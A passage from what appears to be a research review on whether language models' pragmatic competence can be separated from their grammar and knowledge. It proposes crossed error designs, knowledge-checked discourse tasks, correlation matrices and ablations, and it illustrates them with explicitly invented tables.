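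Different forms of agreement, such as "these books" and "the keys are", had more units in common. But agreement units overlapped only about 6–8% with units for other kinds of grammar, compared with 13% with units that responded to a changed noun or verb in a grammatical sentence. By this measure, agreement was closer to word choice than to the rest of grammar, yet few people would conclude that agreement and the rest of grammar are separate competences.

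A convincing comparison therefore needs several grammar tasks and several pragmatic ones. To show that grammar and pragmatics use different mechanisms, the tasks within each group would have to share more mechanisms with one another than with tasks in the other group. The multitrait-multimethod design for test scores follows the same reasoning. Pragmatics might not form a single group, since people's ability to understand social conventions varies somewhat independently of their ability to draw inferences from general knowledge.

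The answer also depends on whether researchers compare individual neurons or combinations of their activity. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activity reflects how formal a sentence is, and the difference between them reflects whether it is grammatical. Formality and grammar would then involve the same two neurons, so a list of neurons would show complete overlap. But a researcher could change formality without affecting grammar by raising both neurons' activity by the same amount.

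Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found arrangements of this kind. In one small network trained on 11 tasks, they tried to separate two tasks with nothing in common. Selecting individual neurons gave a score of 0.00 on an index of double dissociation, while looking for combinations of neurons gave 0.47. In language models, they also found separate combinations for sentence structure and meaning, even though many of the same neurons contributed to both. Even if Tsvilodub and colleagues' units serve both pragmatics and language, the two could still use separate combinations of those units.

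Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) trained simple classifiers to read social distinctions from the activity of a small Japanese model. For honorifics, the classifier was 96% accurate, and the model changed its preferred wording to suit the situation in 93% of items. For indirect refusals, the classifier was 95% accurate, but the model changed its preference in only 43% of items. Braun attributes this gap to flawed items that confounded politeness with length. For words that depend on who belongs to the speaker's group, the classifier failed, but the model still changed its preference in 79% of items.

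Shared mechanisms wouldn't prove that grammar and pragmatics are a single ability. Two abilities can rely on the same components to read a sentence and on different processing after that. Disabling the shared components could then harm both abilities, even though further training of the intact model might improve only one. Conversely, a model could use separate components for two abilities that always improve together because they benefit from the same training text.

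The models in most of these studies are also much smaller than the strongest current ones. Hanna and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because their method needs too much memory and computation for larger models. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference between the effects in their smaller and larger models, but the largest had only 72 billion parameters. Training matters too. Hanna and colleagues expected instruction tuning to make little difference to circuits, but they didn't test this. Models' explanations of implied meaning generally improve after such tuning.

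Researchers could now extend circuit methods to simple hints, because newer models do much better on these. If Juan replied to the party invitation with "I have the day off" instead of "I have to work", the implied answer would change from "no" to "yes", much as changing "keys" to "key" changes the verb. Researchers could then disrupt the circuit for hints and test grammar, and vice versa. If disrupting the grammar circuits made the model worse at hints, they would need to check whether it could still understand the literal sentence.

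## What experiment would separate pragmatic competence from grammar and knowledge?

A convincing experiment would introduce errors of grammar and errors of tact independently in the same sentences. It would also check what a model knows before attributing its mistakes to poor social judgment, and compare many models in more than one test format. Researchers have run parts of this experiment on language models, but not all of it. The strongest result would be a double dissociation, in which researchers can impair either grammar or pragmatics without harming the other.

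### Planting both kinds of error

Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei showed learners a film with inappropriate lines and ungrammatical lines, but none that were both. A crossed design includes every combination of appropriateness and grammaticality. The simplest way to build one is to keep the words the same and change the hearer.

| What the speaker says | To a brother | To a neighbour the speaker has never met |
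|---|---|---|
| "Feed my cat for two days, will you?" | Grammatical, appropriate | Grammatical, inappropriate |
| "Feed my cat for two day, will you?" | Ungrammatical, appropriate | Ungrammatical, inappropriate |

The wording is the same in both columns, so length and vocabulary can't explain a difference between them. A second set of lines should use wording that suits the neighbour but would sound sarcastic to the brother, such as "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly feed my cat for two days?" Without such lines, a model that objected to anything said to a stranger would seem to have good judgment.

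For each line, the researcher asks in separate conversations whether it contains a grammatical mistake and whether it suits the hearer. Sensitivity to an error is how often the model reports it when it is there, minus how often the model reports it when it isn't. Suppose a model calls lines unsuitable at these invented rates:

| | Appropriate line | Inappropriate line |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 10% | 60% |
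| Ungrammatical | 30% | 70% |

The model calls inappropriate lines unsuitable 65% of the time on average and appropriate ones 20%, so its sensitivity to inappropriateness is 45 points. It calls ungrammatical lines unsuitable 50% of the time on average and grammatical ones 35%, so a grammatical mistake makes it 15 points more likely to call a line unsuitable, even though the mistake has no bearing on tact.

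A sensitivity of 90 points for grammar in the same model would not be enough to show that grammar and pragmatic competence are separate, because "two day" may be easier to spot than a blunt request. Native speakers' judgments of the same lines would show how obvious each error is. A second model that was more sensitive to pragmatic errors than to grammatical ones would be even better evidence.

#### What models have done so far

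The closest experiment compares different errors but doesn't test them in combination. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, changed the endings of 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" to make one version ungrammatical ("water cold"), one pragmatically odd ("cold tears") and one semantically odd ("cold laptops", which nobody can drink). They then measured each sentence's surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns the sentence a lower probability.

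All three changes raised surprisal in all eight models. In seven of the models, the increase for the pragmatically odd endings didn't differ significantly from the increase for the ungrammatical ones, and in the eighth it was larger. The semantically odd endings raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical ones in every model.

A low probability doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. In a crossed design, the researcher knows which error distinguishes two versions, so comparing their probabilities can still show whether the model is sensitive to that error. But a larger change in probability doesn't necessarily mean the model has a better command of that kind of rule. The study also provides little evidence about manners, since wanting a glass of tears is strange but not rude.

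Asking the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical has a different weakness, because the question also tests whether the model knows what "grammatical" means (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). Three versions of GPT-3 beat chance on such questions, but their accuracy was low and they tended to answer yes.

Researchers can also look for grammaticality in a model's internal activity. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect it there in all 25 models tested, but only from the point where a sentence went wrong. If questions, probabilities and internal activity all ranked two models the same way, the ranking would be unlikely to result from the choice of measure. Crossing grammatical errors with socially inappropriate requests is still only a proposal.

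### Checking the knowledge behind each answer

The next part of the experiment uses a discourse completion task, because a model's judgments of lines don't show what it would say itself. A model that gives an unsuitable answer may not know the right wording, a social rule or a relevant fact. Researchers can test for each separately.

Here is an example item: "Your new colleague Yusuf is fasting for Ramadan. You want to talk through a project with him at noon today, and you usually have such talks over lunch. What do you say to him?" A suitable answer proposes meeting in the office or asks Yusuf what would suit him. "Shall we grab a bite and talk it over?" is friendly and grammatical, but tactless.

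| Check | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Wording | Suggest to another colleague that they meet in the office instead of the café |
| Social rule | Accept that it is considerate not to invite someone to a meal during a fast, and reject the opposite |
| Facts | Accept that people fasting for Ramadan don't eat at noon, and reject the opposite |

Each check needs its own conversation, because asking about fasting first would give the answer away. For the wording check, the model has to write the suggestion itself, because it might recognise a good one without being able to produce it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a model that ranked a correct answer above every incorrect one but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. That answer was a fact, but a model could fail in the same way with a polite phrase.

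Pairing each rule with its opposite identifies models that agree with everything, but a model will still pass about a quarter of the pairs it guesses on. If it has learned 60 of 100 rules and guesses on the other 40, it will pass about 70, ten of them by luck. Adding a second, differently worded pair for each rule would reduce the lucky passes from ten to two or three.

The rule check also shouldn't include questions about whether a rule applies. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) examines NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of social norms on which models score much lower when the prompt names only a country than when it states the relevant rule. Most of the drop came from items where the right answer was "neither" because the rule didn't apply, so the low scores were weak evidence of whether models could tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. In Yusuf's case, noticing that the rule about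 fasting applies to a working lunch is part of the social judgment that the main item should measure. If the check tested this too, the test would exclude some of the failures it was designed to find.

The main result is then:

**application score = appropriate answers on items where the model passed all three checks / number of such items**

### Two models with the same total

Suppose two models each answer 100 items and give 60 appropriate answers. All the figures are invented.

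| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers | 60 | 60 |
| Items with all three checks passed | 60 | 95 |
| Appropriate answers on those items | 54 | 59 |
| **Application score** | **90%** | **62%** |
| Failures after passing all three checks | 6 | 36 |
| Failures after missing at least one check | 34 | 4 |

An ordinary benchmark would score the two models equally. Model A usually answers suitably when it has the wording, the social rule and the facts an item requires, but it often lacks at least one of them. If most of its missed checks concern social rules, training on customs might help. Model B nearly always has all three, but still answers more than a third of those items unsuitably. More etiquette manuals in its training data would probably help little.

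The 95% confidence intervals for the two application scores are about 80–95% and 52–71%, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the two scores cover different items. Model A may have passed the checks mainly on well-known customs, for which its training text also contained many good replies. A fairer comparison uses only the items on which both models passed all three checks.

Another test is to state the rule and the fact in the prompt. If Model B still invites Yusuf to lunch, missing knowledge can't be the reason. If it stops, the explanation is less clear, because the added sentence also directs the model's attention to what matters. Researchers could reduce this cue by listing the rule among several irrelevant ones. Native speakers should take the whole test too, since even people who know a rule sometimes forget it.

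### Which of these checks have researchers used?

*CultureForest* (2026) comes closest to the test with three checks. Each of its 5,378 questions about everyday customs in 53 countries and regions depends on three norms. The researchers tested whether a model knew each norm by pairing it with its negation, then compared the model's accuracy on questions where it knew most of the norms with its accuracy on the rest.

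Models were more accurate when they knew the norms, but knowledge didn't fully explain their accuracy. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the leading models even though it knew the fewest norms. Knowing the norms made almost no difference in the two smallest Qwen3.5 models (0.8 and 2 billion parameters), but a clear difference appeared at 4 billion. Adding the norms to the prompt improved every model's score without changing the ranking of the leading models.

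The comparison does not fully separate knowing the norms from applying them. A model counted as having the knowledge if it knew two of the three norms, but a fully correct answer could depend on the third. The comparison also had the model judge ready-made options instead of writing its own replies, and it included no checks of wording or grammar.

The leading models scored 92–96% when they chose one option out of four, but 25–53% when they judged each option separately. The scoring exaggerates this drop, because a question counted as correct only if all four judgments were right. A model that got 85% of its judgments right would get all four right about 52% of the time if its errors were independent.

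*CultureForest* also tested open-ended replies but didn't split those results by knowledge. The leading models almost never broke a norm outright, but roughly a quarter to a half of their replies neither followed nor broke the norm. Some of these replies may have been evasive, and others may not have touched on the subject. A DCT item that allows only one short turn would make such replies less common.

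Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, kept the required knowledge constant and made it harder to apply. They started with Korean exam questions on subjects such as law and culture, listed the knowledge behind each one, and had GPT-5.5 write harder questions that used only that knowledge. With the list, 1.9% of the new questions required outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% without it.

Each of 30 sets of matched questions had an original that stated how a rule applied to the case, a harder version that left the reader to work this out, and a hardest version in which two or more rules competed. Failures to apply knowledge made up 37% of three Korean models' errors on the originals, 60% on the harder versions and 77% on the hardest. In the full set of questions, the eight models tested still scored only 63–94% at the hardest level when given the relevant facts. Explaining how the facts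 related to one another raised accuracy by a further 3 to 15 points.

The same method would work for Yusuf. An easier version could say that he can't eat until sunset. A harder one could mention only that it is Ramadan and that he had breakfast before dawn. But strong models may not show any gap between the two versions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both the harder and the hardest questions in the matched sets.

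Conditioning on knowledge can also help in studies of model internals. *The Culture Within* (2026) used a classifier to predict when a model would resist a false statement about a country's customs. The classifier worked equally well on the cases where the model knew the true custom, so it was not just detecting whether the model had that knowledge.

Together these studies make the three-check DCT practical, but some parts are still proposals: the wording check, scoring grammar in the same answers, and calculating an application score from what models write.

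### Comparing many models in several formats

The application score separates pragmatic competence from knowledge. To learn whether pragmatic competence also varies independently of grammar, researchers would need to test both abilities in many models, using at least two formats for each ability. This is the multitrait-multimethod design used with language learners, with models in place of people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) makes the same substitution for general benchmarks and describes the analogy with human test-takers as mathematical, not cognitive.

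The models could choose between two sentences in one format and write their own in the other. The invented matrix shows how four scores might correlate across 100 models.

| | Grammar, choosing | Grammar, writing | Pragmatics, choosing | Pragmatics, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar, choosing** | 1 | | | |
| **Grammar, writing** | 0.70 | 1 | | |
| **Pragmatics, choosing** | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 | |
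| **Pragmatics, writing** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1 |

The two grammar scores correlate at 0.70 and the two pragmatics scores at 0.65, although the format differs within each pair. Grammar and pragmatics correlate at only 0.45 when the model chooses an answer in both tests and 0.40 when it writes one in both. When the formats also differ, the correlation is 0.30. The tests therefore distinguish grammar from pragmatics in this example, and sharing a format raises the correlation between the two by 0.10 to 0.15.

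Dividing the last figure by the typical correlation within an ability gives an estimate of the correlation between the abilities themselves: 0.30 / √(0.70 × 0.65) = 0.44.

| Average correlation between | Two abilities | One ability | Mainly format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different formats | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Different abilities, same format | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Different abilities, different formats | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

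No published matrix for language models has this form. One reason is that researchers study pragmatics much less than the rest of language. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) classified 15,934 papers on language models from four major conferences in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*. Only 560 (3.5%) studied pragmatic competence directly, compared with 3,551 (22.3%) for "semantic" competence, which includes grammar in their scheme.

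### One factor that dominates everything

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, which is the greatest obstacle to separating pragmatic competence from grammar and knowledge. Three factor analyses show how strong this tendency is.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks of general capability. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

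Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 language models on 12 tests. They expected four abilities under a general one, as in theories of human intelligence, but that statistical model failed. They settled on a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

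Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found more structure in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, representing comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22.

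#### What these factors say about grammar

None of the three analyses included a battery of pragmatics tests, so even the 75% doesn't show that tact belongs to the general factor. Burnell and colleagues included BLiMP, which compares the probabilities a model gives to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It loaded 0.80 on the language modelling factor and close to zero on the other two.

The factor could reflect the format of the tests as easily as a grammatical ability separate from comprehension and reasoning. The other tests of language modelling measured how well a model predicts text, so they relied on probabilities too, while most of the remaining tasks required an answer. The statistical model also fitted poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge and as one would expect with only 29 language models.

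They also found that instruction-tuned models tended to score lower on language modelling (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Tuning a model to answer requests makes it worse at predicting ordinary web text, whether or not its grammar suffers. This is a simpler explanation for the lower language modelling scores than two separate abilities, which opposite effects of the same training would otherwise suggest.

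#### Allowing for size

A dominant factor doesn't prove there is only one ability. Among children aged four to twelve, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Larger models trained on more text could likewise be better at both grammar and pragmatics without either ability depending on the other.

Researchers can estimate how much correlation would remain among models of the same size. If two tests correlate with each other at *r*, and each correlates with size at *s*, the remaining correlation is:

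**(*r* − *s*²) / (1 − *s*²)**

Suppose grammar and pragmatics correlate at 0.70, and each correlates with model size at 0.80. Controlling for size reduces the correlation between them to (0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.17. If two grammar tests correlate at 0.85 and each also correlates with size at 0.80, the same adjustment reduces their correlation to 0.58. The grammar tests would still appear to measure a common ability, but most of the correlation between grammar and pragmatics would be gone.

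Real scores don't separate so neatly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. Controlling for model size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Something besides size, such as better training data, must also raise scores across tasks.

The scale of the scores mattered more. When Kearns used ordinary percentages, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. But percentages are compressed near the top and bottom, so going from 93% to 98% may take as much improvement as going from 50% to 70%. After Kearns stretched both ends of the scale, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. That analysis also included model size, but leaving it out produced nearly the same factors, so the rescaling seems to have caused the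 change.

The number of factors found also depends on the method. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which indicated a single factor. Ilić and Gignac got the same result with it, but their one-factor model fitted badly, and they cite evidence that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time. A smaller pragmatic factor could therefore exist alongside a very large general one.

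### Ceilings, families and formats

Grammar scores near 100% can make grammar and pragmatics look like separate abilities when they aren't. Suppose every model gets about 99% on a grammar test with 200 items. Each score then has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, about two thirds of the variance in their scores will be noise. Even if grammar and pragmatics were the same ability, the two tests could then correlate at no more than about 0.58.

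A grammar test can also miss a difference between grammar and pragmatic competence if models already score near the maximum, because training that improves only grammar can't raise the score much further. Harder constructions would help, as would languages in which current models still make grammatical mistakes. Small models trained on limited text are another option, though Askari and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks for such models don't directly test pragmatics.

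Testing related models can also create a misleading correlation between grammar and pragmatics. If 50 models are adjusted copies of one original and another 50 are copies of a second, the sample is closer to two models than to a hundred. If one family is better at both grammar and pragmatics, the two abilities will seem positively correlated even if they are unrelated within each family. The correlation will seem negative if one family is better at grammar and the other at pragmatics.

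Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical scores or similar names. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave much the same results. But models with different names can still share an ancestor, so researchers should report correlations within families as well as between them, and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole families. Even then, the models aren't a random sample. Kearns points out that companies may release only those that do well in internal tests.

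A difference in answer format alone can make two models appear to differ in grammar and pragmatics. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same type of text puzzle in multiple-choice and free-answer formats. GPT-5 scored 54.0% on multiple choice and 60.5% on free answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0% and 38.5%. If the multiple-choice version had been labelled "grammar" and the free-answer version "pragmatics", Claude would have seemed slightly better at grammar and GPT-5 much better at pragmatics.

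### Impairing one ability at a time

Correlations describe existing models, but researchers can also take one model and try to damage each ability separately. In the invented results below, "pragmatics" is a DCT on which the undamaged model has passed all the knowledge checks.

| Version of the model | Grammar | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 92% | 80% |
| Grammar components disrupted | 70% | 79% |
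| Pragmatics components disrupted | 91% | 58% |
| Random components disrupted | 91% | 79% |

The third row alone would not be enough, because if the pragmatics test were harder, mild damage to the whole model might lower that score first. The second row shows the reverse pattern, which a harder pragmatics test can't explain. The random disruption shows that losing a few components doesn't do much harm in itself.

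*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) provides a template. Davies and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words, on 14 tasks that each depended on a different relation between words. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence by recognising that a laser is a kind of device. They trained a classifier to detect each relation in the model's activity, then altered the activity just enough to change the classifier's output. After this change, a competent model should get worse at the task that depends on that relation and stay about the same on the others.

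Researchers could alter the activity that represents whether a noun is plural. This should change "the keys are" to "the keys is" but leave the politeness of a request unchanged. Altering the activity that represents the hearer as a stranger should remove softening phrases without affecting verb endings. The experiments that disabled units responding to stories about beliefs tested pragmatics and general language, but they didn't do the reverse by disabling units for grammar.

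Researchers could also further train one copy of a model on tactful replies full of grammatical mistakes and another on grammatical but tactless ones. A copy might learn only a habit, so they should also ask it to judge both kinds of reply and to write as carefully as it can. If its mistakes then disappear, the training has changed how it usually writes but left its ability intact.

### Which results would count?

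Researchers should settle the criteria before seeing the scores. The table is for an experiment with new items, raters who don't know which model wrote each answer, and a native-speaker baseline.

| Result | How to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Researchers can impair each ability while sparing the other | Strong evidence for a split between grammar and pragmatics |
| One model is better at grammar and another at pragmatics, in both formats | Evidence for that split |
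| A model that passes all three checks still answers much less appropriately than native speakers who pass them | Evidence for a split between pragmatics and knowledge |
| Grammar and pragmatics correlate at nearly 1 after allowing for random error, with no scores near the ceiling | Evidence against a split between grammar and pragmatics |
| Every attempt to impair one ability also impairs the other, in many models and with several methods | Evidence against that split |
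| A model's failures disappear on items where it passes the checks | Evidence against a split between pragmatics and knowledge |
| A model has near-perfect grammar and a low pragmatics score | Neither, because the second test may be harder or require missing knowledge |
| Grammar at the ceiling correlates weakly with pragmatics | Neither |
| A general factor explains most of the variance | Neither, unless nothing specific to grammar or pragmatics remains |

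The experiment also needs a definition of a "spared" ability. A decline that isn't statistically significant may still be large if the test is short. Researchers could decide in advance to count an ability as spared only if the whole confidence interval for its decline lies below, say, three percentage points. With 80% accuracy and separate items for the two versions, this would take thousands of items. Testing both versions on the same items would take far fewer, because most answers wouldn't change.

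The result may also differ between parts of pragmatics, which are partly independent in people. A model's command of conventions might be separable from its grammar even if its ability to take a hint is not. Researchers should therefore analyse requests, refusals and hints separately before combining them, because an average could hide a separation in one of them.
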